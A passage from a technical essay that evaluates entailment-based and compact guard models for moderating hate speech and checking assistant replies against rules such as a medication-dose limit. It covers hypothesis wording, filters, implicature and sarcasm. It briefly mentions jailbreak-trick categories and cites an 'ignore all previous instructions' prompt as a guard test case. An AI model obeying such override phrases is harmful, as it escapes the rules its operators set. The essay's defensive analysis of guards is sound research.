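The clearest early error analysis is in *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* by Goldzycher and Schneider (2022). They tested BART-large, a language model fine-tuned on MultiNLI, on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English posts designed to expose classifiers' errors. Its makers wrote templates after talking to staff of non-governmental organisations, then filled the gaps with seven groups, such as women, Muslims and disabled people. The posts cover 29 types of hate speech and of harmless text that resembles it. Goldzycher and Schneider dropped the model's neutral score, as its creators advised, and set the threshold at 0.5.

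They began by testing different wordings of the hypothesis. "That contains hate speech." gave the highest accuracy, 79.4%, while "That example is hate speech." and "That is hateful." gave the lowest, 66.6%. Wordings with "contains" averaged 78.2% and those with "is" averaged 73.9%. Some differences are hard to explain by meaning. For example, "This text is hateful." scored 78.7%, about 12 points more than "That is hateful."

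Because 68.8% of the posts are hateful, a guard that flagged every post would be right 68.8% of the time, which is better than the two worst wordings. The best wording beat Perspective, Google's moderation tool, which scored 76.6%, and two BERT classifiers trained on hate speech data, which scored 60.2% and 63.2%, even though the model had not been trained on any labelled examples of hate speech. However, Goldzycher and Schneider identified the best wording by its score on HateCheck itself. The average over all the wordings they tried was 75.1%, slightly below Perspective, and is a better guide to the accuracy a company would get if it had no labelled posts to compare wordings on.

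Other kinds of models are also sensitive to wording, as NLI models are. *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (2026) describes a model that matches recordings to written descriptions. Replacing "This audio contains abusive speech" with more elaborate descriptions of hate or offence improved its score by about 12 points out of 100. Even with the best description, the model scored 65.6, whereas a simple classifier trained on labelled recordings scored 76.6.

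Goldzycher and Schneider then broke down the accuracy of the hypothesis "That contains hate speech." by type of post. The last column of the table shows the accuracy after four repairs.

| Type of post | Hateful? | Accuracy with one hypothesis (%) | Accuracy with all four repairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denounces hate by quoting it | No | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Denounces hate by referring to it directly | No | 0.0 | 8.5 |
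| Abuses an individual, but not as a member of a protected group | No | 7.7 | 78.5 |
| Abuses an unprotected group, such as a profession | No | 11.3 | 95.2 |
| Negates a hateful statement | No | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| Uses a slur that the speaker's own group has reclaimed | No | 33.3 | 65.4 |
| Swears harmlessly | No | 43.0 | 93.0 |
| Abuses an object | No | 63.1 | 100.0 |
| Expresses hate by negating a positive statement | Yes | 100.0 | 97.1 |
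| Implies something derogatory | Yes | 89.3 | 76.4 |
| Expresses hate with a slur | Yes | 85.4 | 72.9 |
| All 3,728 posts | | 79.4 | 87.3 |

Most of the errors are false alarms. The guard caught at least 98.6% of the explicit hate and threats. It let through 96.0% of neutral statements about the seven groups and 97.4% of positive ones, so a group's name alone did not usually trigger it. Hostile language triggered it regardless of the target and whether the author endorsed the language.

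The guard caught every post that expressed hate by negating something positive, but it also flagged two thirds of the posts that negated something hateful. These results are not evidence that it understands negation, because a guard that flagged most sentences combining a group, a harsh word or two and "not" would get similar scores on both.

### Four repairs and what they cost

Goldzycher and Schneider designed each repair to correct one kind of error, using extra hypotheses and the same model.

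The *target filter* checks whether the text entails a sentence such as "This text is about women." for any of the seven groups, and cancels the flag if it entails none of them. It raised accuracy on abuse of individuals by 70.8 points and on abuse of unprotected groups by 83.9. But it also cancelled some correct flags, and accuracy fell by 14.6 points on posts that expressed hate with a slur and by 12.7 on posts with disguised spellings, such as digits in place of letters. Goldzycher and Schneider suggest that the model failed to recognise misspelled group names.

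The *counterspeech filter* is for posts that quote hate to condemn it. A program replaces the quotation with "[X]". The model then tests whether the quotation contains hate speech and whether the rest of the post entails "This text supports [X]." The guard flags the post only if both are true. Accuracy on denouncements that quote hate rose from 0% to 100%.

The *reclaimed-slur filter* cancels the flag if the post entails "This text is about myself." It corrected about a third of the reclaimed slurs, but it lowered the score by 10 points on implied derogation and by 3 on direct threats, perhaps because people often make threats in the first person.

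The last repair adds a check for *dehumanising comparisons*. It flags a post that is about one of the seven groups, has a negative sentiment, and is also about rats, insects, apes or the like. It had no effect on detection of the implied derogation it was meant to catch, and added only 0.2 points overall.

Together the four repairs raised accuracy on HateCheck by 7.9 points. They also made the guard miss more hate, as the bottom rows of the table show, so a company that worries more about missed violations than about false alarms might prefer the unrepaired version. The repairs also require more computation, because the full system has 16 hypotheses for a single rule and each one needs another pass through the model.

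Goldzycher and Schneider had designed the repairs around the errors on HateCheck, so they also tested the repairs on ETHOS, a set of 997 real comments from YouTube and Reddit. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6%, close to the 80.0% of a BERT classifier trained on ETHOS. The target filter alone accounted for 9.1 of those 10 points. The counterspeech filter, which had contributed most on HateCheck, changed nothing, and the alarm for dehumanising comparisons slightly reduced accuracy.

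The counterspeech filter's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. The filter ignores hate outside the quotation, so it could pass a post that quotes a slur, disagrees with it, and then adds new abuse. When Goldzycher and Schneider also tested the surrounding text for hate, the whole gain disappeared. They think the model mistook the anger of people condemning hate for hate. Adding the target filter to this stricter version recovered only 6.9 of the 100 points.

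We also can't tell from HateCheck whether the model can distinguish support for a quotation from opposition to it, because every post in that category opposes the quotation. A model that never found support would score 100% too. The score depended on the wording, with 100% for "This text supports [X].", 69.4% for "This text is for [X]." and 0% for "That example is for [X]."

A follow-up a year later, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection* (Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues, 2023), tested the filters in Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The filters again improved performance on HateCheck, which exists in all five languages, but mostly reduced it on ordinary test sets of tweets. Goldzycher and colleagues suspect that their model was too small to predict entailment reliably for the extra hypotheses.

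They also found that training on entailment pairs helped when there were few labelled examples in the target language, and helped less as the number of examples grew. Training on English hate speech helped more in every setting they compared, and they recommend it for general use. They suggest writing extra hypotheses only when a developer knows what kind of text to expect and has no matching data. A company with a new rule about doses might well be in that position.

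More recent work suggests that splitting a rule into several questions is sound but needs a stronger model. *xList-Hate* (2026) replaced the single question of whether a text is hateful with a checklist, and put the questions to general language models instead of NLI models. With almost all models of 3 billion parameters or more, the checklist did better on every dataset, including HateCheck and ETHOS. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it helped slightly on some datasets and hurt slightly on others. This fits Goldzycher and colleagues' suspicion about model size.

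Even with a larger model, combining answers can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In *PL-Guard* (2026), a language model estimates the probability that each of several facts holds in an exchange, and a separate logic program applies written rules to determine whether the exchange breaks the policy. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar, 22.0% of harmful requests got an answer with no guard, 6.0% with an LLM judge, and 0.5% with PL-Guard. But PL-Guard also caused 14.4% of the harmless requests to be refused, compared with 5.2% for the judge.

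### CrossingGuard

Goldzycher and Schneider used an unmodified general NLI model. In November 2025, the developer Lee Miller released CrossingGuard, a family of NLI models trained specifically to be guards. The accompanying article, *CrossingGuard-NLI* (2025), recommends hypotheses that describe an act and begin with words such as "The prompt" or "The user", followed by a verb such as "asks", "seeks" or "advocates". For instance, a company could block gossip about a scandal by testing "The prompt requests information about a corporate executive incident at a public event". CrossingGuard gave this hypothesis an entailment probability of 99.9% for a question about a chief executive filmed at a Coldplay concert.

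CrossingGuard gave a sales message about data pipelines a 99.7% probability of contradiction. A model trained on photo captions might have labeled it neutral, since the message has nothing to do with executives or concerts. So CrossingGuard at least sometimes applies the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever a text doesn't state as false.

Miller built the training data from prompts in existing safety datasets. A language model wrote three hypotheses for each prompt, one for each label. The procedure penalised hypotheses that were easy for an existing NLI model and rewrote overly specific ones in more general terms. It also discouraged entailment and contradiction hypotheses that were too similar, since adding "not" can easily turn one into the other. This makes the data more varied, but probably also gives the model fewer training examples in which a single "not" changes the label.

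No person appears to have labelled the pairs. An NLI model and a language model each labelled the training pairs, and a second language model decided the label for the roughly one quarter on which their labels differed. Miller used all three models to label the test pairs. The model card, *CrossingGuard Large*, reports 92.0% accuracy on the test set, while general NLI models scored between 70.2% and 87.8%. This shows that the training worked, but the 92.0% measures agreement with other models, and human reviewers might have labelled the disputed quarter differently. The general model that scored 87.8% also helped select the hypotheses, so its score may be inflated.

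The general NLI models differ in performance, and their entailment scores are only a rough guide for a company choosing among them. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark of classification without labelled examples, found that NLI models' classification performance rose almost linearly with their entailment performance. Ma and colleagues, however, had found that five models with nearly identical MultiNLI scores differed widely in classifying topics. A clearly stronger NLI model is therefore likely to be a better classifier, but a small difference in entailment scores is weak evidence of which model will classify better, and even the best general model may be far from good enough for a particular rule.

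Miller also gives an example of a false match. CrossingGuard tested the request "Can you put on some Andrew Hill for me?" (Hill was a jazz pianist) against hypotheses about four things the user might want. It scored playing music at 99.8%, but it also scored sending a message or communicating with someone at 71.0%. Miller thinks the cause was the phrase "put on" followed by a person's name, which is common when people talk about phone calls. The error does no harm in an app that picks the most likely intent. A guard can't rely on the top score alone, because it tests each rule separately and one reply may break several. It would have raised a false alarm here with a threshold of 50%, or even the 70% that Miller's routing example treats as high confidence.

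CrossingGuard would need more work before it could check the dose rule, because Miller trained it on prompts. It could presumably detect that a user is asking for a dose, but asking doesn't break the rule. It would have to check whether the assistant's response recommends a dose, and responses don't "request" or "seek" things in the way the training hypotheses describe.

Speed could also be a problem. On the hardware Miller used, CrossingGuard Large scores about 361 pairs a second, so a company with 100 rules could check fewer than four messages a second on one such machine.

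### Guards that take labels without entailment

Two guards from 2026 avoid this extra computation and still let a developer describe a category in words when using the model, which is the main attraction of entailment. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) puts the names of all the categories and the text to be checked into a single sequence, with a marker in front of each name. The model turns each marker into a vector, as BERT does with its front marker, and a small classifier turns that vector into a score for the category. The model therefore covers every category in one pass, and it uses no hypothesis and no neutral or contradiction label.

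GLiGuard checks whether a prompt or a response is safe, whether a response is a refusal, which of 14 kinds of harm a text involves, and which of 11 tricks a prompt uses to get round an assistant's rules. The category closest to the dose rule is "regulated advice", which covers unauthorised medical guidance but also legal and financial guidance. Zaratiana and colleagues trained the model on examples with human safety labels, and had GPT-4.1 add labels for the kinds of harm and the tricks.

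GLiGuard's reported F1 scores averaged 87.7 out of 100 on five prompt benchmarks and 82.7 on four response benchmarks. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught. The best of the six larger guards in the comparison scored 89.4 on prompts and 84.1 on responses. GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters, while the others have between 7 and 27 billion, and it was up to 16 times as fast as one of the 8-billion-parameter guards. Its weakest result on responses was 74.3 on XSTest, where the best guard scored 94.7.

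Its final verdict also combines several answers, flagging a text if either the safety classifier labels it unsafe or the model detects any kind of harm. Compared with the safety classifier alone, this raised the score by 4.3 points on one benchmark of plainly dangerous prompts but lowered the score by 4.0 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which has more borderline cases. On responses, the gains and losses cancelled out exactly.

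The other guard, *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026), also processes the labels and the text together, but it then compares a vector for the text with a vector for each label. Stepanov and Smechov trained it on 996 labels arranged in three levels, including some for harmless text that merely sounds dangerous, such as general medical information and counterspeech. Across 12 safety datasets, the largest Opir model averaged 0.8045 on a version of F1 that gives safe and unsafe texts equal weight. They call this the highest score in their conclusion, but in their table it is second to NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, at 0.8061. At the longest text length they tested, Opir typically took about 26 milliseconds and Nemotron about 98.

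GLiGuard averaged only 0.6914 in the same comparison. Much of the gap comes from benchmarks that Zaratiana and colleagues hadn't used, so an average of this kind depends as much on the choice of benchmarks as on the guard. Opir's best result, 0.9791, was on prompts from WildGuard, and its training data included other examples from the same source. Opir did worse than GLiGuard at assigning categories in OR-Bench, a benchmark built to expose needless refusals. Stepanov and Smechov call this Opir's principal failure.

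These results weaken the practical argument for entailment, since a developer can name categories at run time without it. But they don't show that naming a category is enough for the dose rule, which has a particular scope and an exception, while "regulated advice" is a kind of harm. Zaratiana and colleagues leave tests of other sets of categories to future work. An NLI hypothesis can at least state the rule's scope in a full sentence, though this helps only if the sentence affects the model's prediction.

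### Which premise each error bears on

The errors of these guards have different causes, and a better model would fix only some of them.

The wording of the hypothesis causes part of the trouble with quoted denouncements. "That contains hate speech." is literally true of a post that quotes hate speech to condemn it, so the model was arguably right to accept the sentence, even though the post doesn't break the rule. This bears on premise 1, that someone can restate the rule exactly, because the sentence describes a post's content, while the rule is about an act. "That is hate speech." would be closer to the rule, but wordings with "is" scored worse overall, and Goldzycher and Schneider break down the errors only for the best wording. Better wording may not be enough. Stepanov and Smechov trained Opir on examples of counterspeech and still list counterspeech and quoted harmful content as cases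 where the right label is hard to settle.

Abuse of individuals or unprotected groups meets one condition for hate speech but not the other. The model responded to the abuse and apparently gave little weight to the target. At least for this model, this is evidence against premise 4, that one sentence can test a rule with several conditions. The target filter provides further evidence, because the same model did much better when a separate hypothesis covered the target. The details of the definition also mattered. On ETHOS, which defines hate speech by characteristics such as religion rather than by a list of groups, the filter gained 9.1 points when its hypotheses named characteristics but only 5.9 when they named groups.

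Reclaimed slurs are a problem for premise 3, that the text supplied settles the matter. Whether a slur is reclaimed depends on who is speaking, and a single post often doesn't show that. Goldzycher and Schneider use "This text is about myself." as a stand-in for the missing information, and they admit that it is crude. Zaratiana and colleagues found a clearer case, "Yes, that is the one.", among the prompts that GLiGuard failed to flag. The benchmark's annotators labelled it unsafe because they had seen the rest of the conversation, but a model given only those words could have got it right only by luck.

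GLiGuard also missed a question about hitting large vehicles to "take out more cars", which contains no explicit word for harm. This error concerns premise 2, which requires entailment to cover the kind of inference involved. A reader would infer the violent meaning, so the definition of entailment allows the inference, but the model failed to make it.

Some apparent errors may be correct verdicts. One benchmark labels "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" as safe, and GLiGuard flagged it. Zaratiana and colleagues argue that a substantial share of the errors they inspected were annotators' mistakes or debatable decisions. They were judging their own guard, but the label on the hit man request seems clearly wrong. Other cases depend on policy, such as whether to flag someone's account of past self-harm. These cases bear on premise 5, because even a model that reproduced the annotators'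 labels perfectly might not give the verdict a particular company wants.

The remaining errors suggest that the models respond to individual words instead of relating the two texts, contrary to premise 6. CrossingGuard's reaction to "put on" is one example. GLiGuard flagged the bare question "Like a gun?" as violence and classified a question about asking somebody on a date as sexual content. It also flagged a request to ignore all previous instructions and act as a marketer, which is worded like an attack but has a harmless purpose.

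Larger models that receive the rules in full make similar mistakes. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guards built on language models, found that these guards often match keywords in a conversation without checking what the rule covers, who is speaking, or whether the speaker affirms or denies the claim. HateCheck found the same weaknesses in a much smaller model four years earlier.

Some small language models can now handle negation. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) tested several models of similar size on 42,000 entailment problems built around negation, without training them for the task. Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 handled the problems reliably, two others solved only some kinds, and Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 gave nearly every pair the same label. A company would therefore need to test its own guard on pairs such as "Take 10 mg" and "Do not take 10 mg" before relying on it.

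## Implied meaning and sarcasm

A checker that can tell "Take 10 mg" from "Do not take 10 mg" may still miss an implied recommendation. Suppose a member of the public asks the general-purpose app how much lisinopril to take, and the assistant answers, "Doctors usually start people like you on 20 milligrams." This is another recommendation worded as a statement of fact, and premise 2 holds only if entailment covers the inference from the statement to the recommendation.

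### Grice's account

The standard explanation of implied meaning comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who presented it in a 1967 lecture and published it in 1975. As the encyclopedia article *Conversational Implicature* explains, he separated what a speaker says from what the speaker implicates. "Amanda and Beau fell in love and got married" suggests that they fell in love first, but if "and" has only its logical meaning, the sentence means only that both things happened.

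Listeners work out what a speaker implies by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, which includes staying relevant. In one of Grice's examples, repeated by Bottyan, one person says that Smith doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days, and another replies that he has been visiting New York a lot. The reply is relevant only if Smith has, or may have, a girlfriend there, so the listener concludes that this is what the speaker means.

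The same reasoning applies to the dose reply. The user asked what to take, so a statement about what doctors usually do would be irrelevant unless it answered that question. "People like you" indicates that the statement applies to this user. The user therefore concludes that the assistant is suggesting 20 mg as a suitable dose for them.

According to Bianchi's *Implicating* (2013), what a sentence implicates does not affect the conditions under which it is true. If doctors do usually start such patients on 20 mg, the reply is true however bad the implied advice is. The assistant could even add "but I'm not suggesting that you take it" without contradicting itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "misleading without lying" among the purposes of implicature, which could equally be used to get round a rule.

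### A strict test and a loose one

The checker misses veiled recommendations like this one if entailment covers only what must be true given the words. Broadening entailment to anything a reader might infer makes the checker also flag "Lisinopril tablets come in several strengths, including 10 mg and 20 mg", because some users will read that as a choice between two doses. Whoever is responsible for that reply can plausibly deny that it recommends anything.

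Deniability matters most when the company penalises a person. A user who loses an account over a hateful post can object that the guard misread the post, and if the guard relied on a faint suggestion, the user may be right. When the guard checks an assistant's reply, the company can block a doubtful one without penalising or accusing anybody. But a loose test then leaves users who wanted to know about tablet strengths without an answer.

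The usual definition of textual entailment falls between these extremes, because it says a text entails a claim if a typical reader would infer that the claim is most likely true. This definition helps only if readers broadly agree about hints and models can learn to judge them as readers do.

### Learning to recognise implied entailments

Havaldar and colleagues call an entailment explicit if it follows from the wording, for example by paraphrase. They call it implied if the reader needs a further step, such as reasoning logically, using world knowledge, drawing a conversational inference or interpreting figurative language. This category of implied entailment is broader than Grice's notion, because a conclusion can take an extra step even if nobody hinted at it.

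The Implied NLI dataset (INLI) tests models on both explicit and implied entailment. The language model Gemini-Pro turned 10,000 items about indirect answers and social norms into premises, then wrote four hypotheses for each. In one premise, Teresa asks Alicia whether she wants to hang out after work, and Alicia answers, "I could do with a stiff drink." The explicit hypothesis is that Alicia could do with a stiff drink, and the implied one is that she hopes to spend time with Teresa.

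They then trained one model on each of four standard datasets and tested it on INLI. The four include ANLI, which contains pairs that people wrote to fool existing models, and WANLI, which contains pairs that a language model drafted and people revised.

| Training dataset | Implied share of its entailments (%) | Implied entailments recognised (%) | Explicit entailments recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
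| SNLI | 9.3 | 50.0 | 94.3 |
| MultiNLI | 3.7 | 52.8 | 96.5 |
| WANLI | 5.5 | 52.5 | 90.5 |
| ANLI | 15.7 | 71.4 | 98.3 |

The shares are estimates from a classifier, though two annotators who checked a sample agreed with 92% of its decisions. The model trained on ANLI, the dataset with the most implied entailments, also recognised the most of them. This suggests that the other models had seen too few examples of implied entailment, although ANLI is also harder in other ways.

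Training on INLI removed much of the problem. A model trained on all four standard datasets labelled 77.8% of INLI pairs correctly when implied and explicit entailments shared one label. Further training on INLI raised this to 90.9% and changed the model's accuracy on the four older datasets by at most 1.3 points. So the entailment format does not itself prevent a model from learning implied meaning.

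Prompting a larger model worked less well than training on INLI. With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly labeled 64.5% of implied entailments and Claude 3 Sonnet 73.8%, compared with 88.5% for the best model trained on INLI. But the test had four labels, so labeling an implied entailment as explicit counted as an error. A rule checker could tolerate that error, because either label would mean a violation.

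The models' training carried over only partly to other kinds of text. A model trained on INLI's conversations scored 96.5% on conversations but 69.5% on its descriptions of social situations. A model trained on the descriptions fell from 91.3% on descriptions to 79.6% on conversations. Havaldar and colleagues warn that training on INLI may not generalise well to medical or legal text, as it would have to for the dose rule.

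People agreed fairly well with INLI's labels. Havaldar and five co-authors labelled 200 pairs, three people to a pair, and the majority matched the dataset's label 93.5% of the time. However, they had first discussed 16 practice pairs, and most of the source material contained a clear hint or a familiar social norm. Nobody had worded the hints to be deniable. Havaldar and colleagues also point out that implications are subjective and that readers from different cultures may draw different ones.

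### Newer models and implicature

Newer language models match people on some implicatures but do worse than people on hints in conversation. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 271 implicatures checked by linguists. Gemma 3 27B matched the human score of 100% on sentences in which "some" suggests "not all". On hints in short exchanges, most of them invented for earlier research, people scored 91% and the best model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 81%.

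On 50 hints from recorded phone calls, people scored 78%, the best model scored 60%, and every other model in the main comparison did worse than guessing. The human score is also a problem for defining entailment by what a typical reader would infer, because the average reader did not draw about a fifth of the implicatures that linguists had accepted as plausible.

Some of the models' success may not have come from interpreting the text. Two models got every "some" item right without seeing the sentence meant to contain the hint. A compliance checker could make a similar mistake if it accepted "The assistant recommended 20 mg" just because 20 mg is a plausible dose.

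Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested whether models notice when a speaker withdraws a hint. If you offer to help and a friend answers that somebody else was looking for a person to buy drinks, the friend is hinting that you should buy them. The friend withdraws the hint by adding "though they must have gotten around to it by now". On the phone calls, the best model both recognised the hint and became less confident of it after the withdrawal in 40% of cases, compared with 72% for people.

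Suppose the reply is "Doctors usually start people like you on 20 milligrams, but I can't give medical advice." On Grice's account, the disclaimer may cancel the implied recommendation. But the user still has the same number and the same reason to trust it, so a company could sensibly count the reply as a violation. A model that identified every cancellation correctly would then give the wrong verdict, unless the hypothesis covered replies that steer a user towards a dose as well as those that recommend one.

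Models can also read too much into a remark. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) placed everyday questions in short scenes and asked twelve models which of five things the speaker most likely meant. On 400 hard cases, the models matched the consensus human answer 45% to 67% of the time, while individual people averaged 88%. Arai and Ren chose these cases partly because people and models disagreed about them, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary remarks.

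Arai and Ren found that models often inferred hostility without good evidence, or based a strong conclusion on one detail of the scene. In one scene, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People understood this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Better prompts raised the score of the smallest model, GPT-5 Nano, from 41% to 73% on the full dataset, but made little difference to larger models. A guard that made the same errors would find insults that the writer didn't intend.

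### Sarcasm and the literal reading

An implicature usually adds something to the literal content. Doctors may really start people on 20 mg, and the reply offers advice as well. Sarcasm instead reverses the literal content. If a user plans to double a dose and the assistant replies, "Sure, take 40 mg, what could possibly go wrong?", the literal reading is an instruction and the intended meaning is a warning. A literal checker would raise a false alarm here, whereas it would miss an insult that somebody had disguised as praise. (The company may want to flag the first reply regardless, since some users will take it at face value.)

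Chakrabarty, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment*, built two kinds of test from collections of ironic messages, many of them tweets. They ran both on RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, after training it on MultiNLI. In the tests of ironic meaning, the premise is the message and the hypothesis is a person's restatement of what its author meant. RoBERTa scored 94.8% and 93.4% on the two sets of this kind. Most restatements only replaced a word with its opposite or added a negation, as in "is great" and "is not great", so the model could succeed by detecting the contradictory wording.

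RoBERTa could also have succeeded without using the text, because every pair in the first set is labelled "not entailed", as are 1,867 of the 2,000 pairs in the second. A program that always gave that answer would score 100% on the first set and 93.35% on the second, where RoBERTa scored 93.42%.

With these labels, a model even scores higher if it misses sarcasm. In one tweet, the author has to read about 70 pages that day and adds the hashtags "great" and "this should be fun". The hypothesis is that the author has to read the pages and that this is bad. A typical reader would infer this, but the official label is "not entailed", so RoBERTa lost a mark for answering "entailed". A high score on this test therefore shows that a model keeps to the literal content, but a compliance checker has to recognize implied meaning.

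The test of ironic *intent* is closer to rule checking. Its premise reports that a named person tweeted something, and its hypothesis is that the person was ironic. A rule check could pair "The assistant replied…" with "The assistant recommended a dose" in the same way. RoBERTa scored 52.8%, compared with 51.9% for always answering "not entailed". A much simpler model that averaged word vectors scored 61.7%. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the fixed template may have differed too much from MultiNLI's pairs.

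A year later, Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the easy cues in *FLUTE*. They started with complaints such as "My next door neighbors are always arguing in our shared hallway." GPT-3 reworded each complaint and added an emotion, in this case that hearing the neighbours argue was annoying. Crowdworkers then made a small edit to turn the reworded version sarcastic, here changing "annoying" to "pleasant". The dataset pairs the original complaint with both the reworded and the sarcastic version. Because the original doesn't contain "annoying", a model can't just match that word with its opposite. The model also has to explain its label, which makes lucky guesses easier to spot.

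A model trained on SNLI with explanations correctly labelled 60.6% of the sarcasm pairs in FLUTE. When its explanation also had to closely resemble the reference, the figure dropped to 2.4%. Resemblance is a crude measure, since a good explanation can use different words, but human raters fully accepted only 14.7% of this model's sarcasm explanations. A model trained on FLUTE got 91.6% of the labels right, and raters accepted 75.3% of its explanations.

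FLUTE still has two of the old weaknesses. All its sarcastic sentences have the label "contradiction", so a model can label them correctly just by detecting a sarcastic tone. The label also again follows the literal wording rather than what the speaker means. Someone who sarcastically calls the arguments "so pleasant" is complaining about the neighbours, which agrees with the original complaint.

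These models are now old, and larger ones detect sarcasm better, though unevenly. *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo beat a RoBERTa model trained for the task on two of six datasets, scoring 78.7 against 69.9 on one of them. On average, prompted models still trailed trained ones. But trained detectors can do much worse on datasets they weren't trained on. In *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (Yi, Xia and Long, 2025), BERT detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.80 on new examples from their training dataset, but as low as 0.30 on other datasets.

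One problem is that datasets differ in who decides what is sarcastic. In one of the six that Yi and colleagues used, the people who wrote the tweets say which ones they meant sarcastically, while in the others readers decide. Textual entailment also depends on readers' judgment. Someone who says "I was only joking" is appealing to what they meant, which a guard built on entailment can infer only from the text.

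### Guard models on implicit and sarcastic hate

Guard models have become much better at catching implicit hate, which expresses contempt for a group without slurs, swearing or open insults. Many of them do so partly by also flagging harmless posts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five systems on HateCheck and its multilingual version, comparing implicit hate with harmless look-alikes, such as posts that quote hate to condemn it.

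The table shows their English results. AUROC is the probability that a system scores a random hateful post above a random harmless one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| System | Implicit hate missed (%) | Harmless look-alikes flagged (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 60.7 | 52.7 | gives no score |
| Toxicity classifier | 42.1 | 51.8 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 15.0 | 41.3 | 0.73 |
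| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 8.6 | 26.2 | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.7 | 60.7 | 0.87 |

The larger Qwen3Guard misses fewer harmful posts and flags fewer harmless ones than the smaller model, so it is better at telling them apart. PolyGuard misses almost no harmful posts but flags three in five harmless ones. Its AUROC is the highest, so a higher threshold for flagging would probably give a better balance, but no threshold would eliminate both kinds of error.

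Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" verdict between "safe" and "unsafe". When Sabadin and colleagues counted "controversial" as a flag, the smaller version flagged between 78% and 85% of the harmless posts in ten of the eleven languages. A company that wants to catch every hint of hate can choose that setting, but it would also block most of the harmless posts that resemble hate.

Native speakers who labelled the English posts reached a balanced accuracy of 0.99, the average of their accuracy on hateful posts and on harmless ones. None of the three guards had an AUROC above 0.59 in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin letters, so greater size hardly helped in those languages.

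These results probably understate how well guards perform in normal use. Sabadin and colleagues tested guards designed to judge requests to a language model under a broad safety policy, whereas HateCheck consists of short statements written to test hate speech detectors. The harmless posts were also not matched one for one with the hateful ones. Two of the three authors work for a company in the same business, though they did not test its product. *HatePrototypes* (2025) gives some independent support to the finding that guards rely on explicit wording. It reports signs that another guard, BLOOMz-Guard, is biased towards explicit hate.

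One experiment on sarcastic hate speech shows both sides of the dilemma. *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) collected 479 Turkish discussion-site entries about Greeks, Jews and Israelis, and refugees. Three native speakers judged whether each entry was sarcastic and whether it was hateful. In one entry that is both, the writer wonders whether Syrians, tired from the war, shouldn't enjoy the beach a little.

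Four classifiers trained on ordinary Turkish hate speech caught 66% to 82% of the literal hate but only 29% to 40% of the sarcastic hate. They often missed mock praise and implied threats. GPT-4.1, with a definition of hate speech in its prompt but no training on the task, caught 98.7% of the literal hate and 81.9% of the sarcastic hate. Its reported precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 55% of the harmless sarcastic entries, compared with 26% of the harmless literal ones. Much of what it wrongly flagged was political criticism. Stronger models released since GPT-4.1 may be better at telling hateful sarcasm from harmless sarcasm.

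### Redefining entailment to include implied meaning

The obvious answer to the dilemma is to count implied meaning as part of entailment. Manning's broad definition allows this, and INLI shows how to train a model on it. If a typical reader of the exchange would infer that the assistant recommended 20 mg, the exchange entails the violation hypothesis and premise 2 holds.

The same-relation claim becomes less informative as entailment becomes broader. Suppose entailment covers every conclusion that a competent reader would draw from the exchange. A reviewer who finds a violation is a competent reader drawing such a conclusion, so rule checking would be entailment by definition. The same-relation claim would then be as uninformative about how to check a rule as the format claim is.

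The claim still has some substance if understanding hints is a general skill, which a model could learn from examples like Alicia's stiff drink and apply to cases like lisinopril. Havaldar and colleagues' transfer results give this moderate support. Accuracy on unfamiliar material was between 69.5% and 85.1%, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four labels, but too low for a company to rely on the model without testing it on the company's own rules.

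This skill alone would not enable a model to identify which hints the rule forbids. Three possible replies are "Doctors usually start people like you on 20 milligrams", "Doctors usually start adults on 10 or 20 milligrams" and "The tablets come in 10 mg and 20 mg". Two reviewers could agree on what each reply suggests, and how strongly, but disagree on whether the second *recommends* a dose. Their disagreement would be about what the rule forbids, which more training on implied entailments can't settle.

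The company can settle it by writing a fuller hypothesis, such as "The assistant told the user, or led the user to believe, that a particular dose was suitable for them." The definition of entailment then doesn't have to change, and the company, instead of the model, decides how much the rule forbids. This moves the difficulty back to premise 1, where somebody has to restate the rule exactly. Alternatively, the company could use INLI's separate labels to block explicit violations automatically and send implied ones to a person.

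A fuller definition doesn't guarantee better verdicts, however. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes an evaluation by Paschalides and colleagues in which adding explicit definitions of hate speech changed up to 28% of some models' predictions without consistently improving them.

The annotators in the Turkish study instead worked out what a sarcastic entry meant first, and then judged whether that meaning was hateful. A checker could copy them by having a language model restate each reply in plain words before the entailment test. "Doctors usually start people like you on 20 milligrams" might become "The assistant suggested that the user start on 20 mg." An ordinary NLI model would probably handle that restatement well, since models trained on the standard datasets recognise more than 90% of explicit entailments. But the language model would already have made the difficult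 decision, which is whether the original reply implied a suggestion.

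## Rules whose application depends on context

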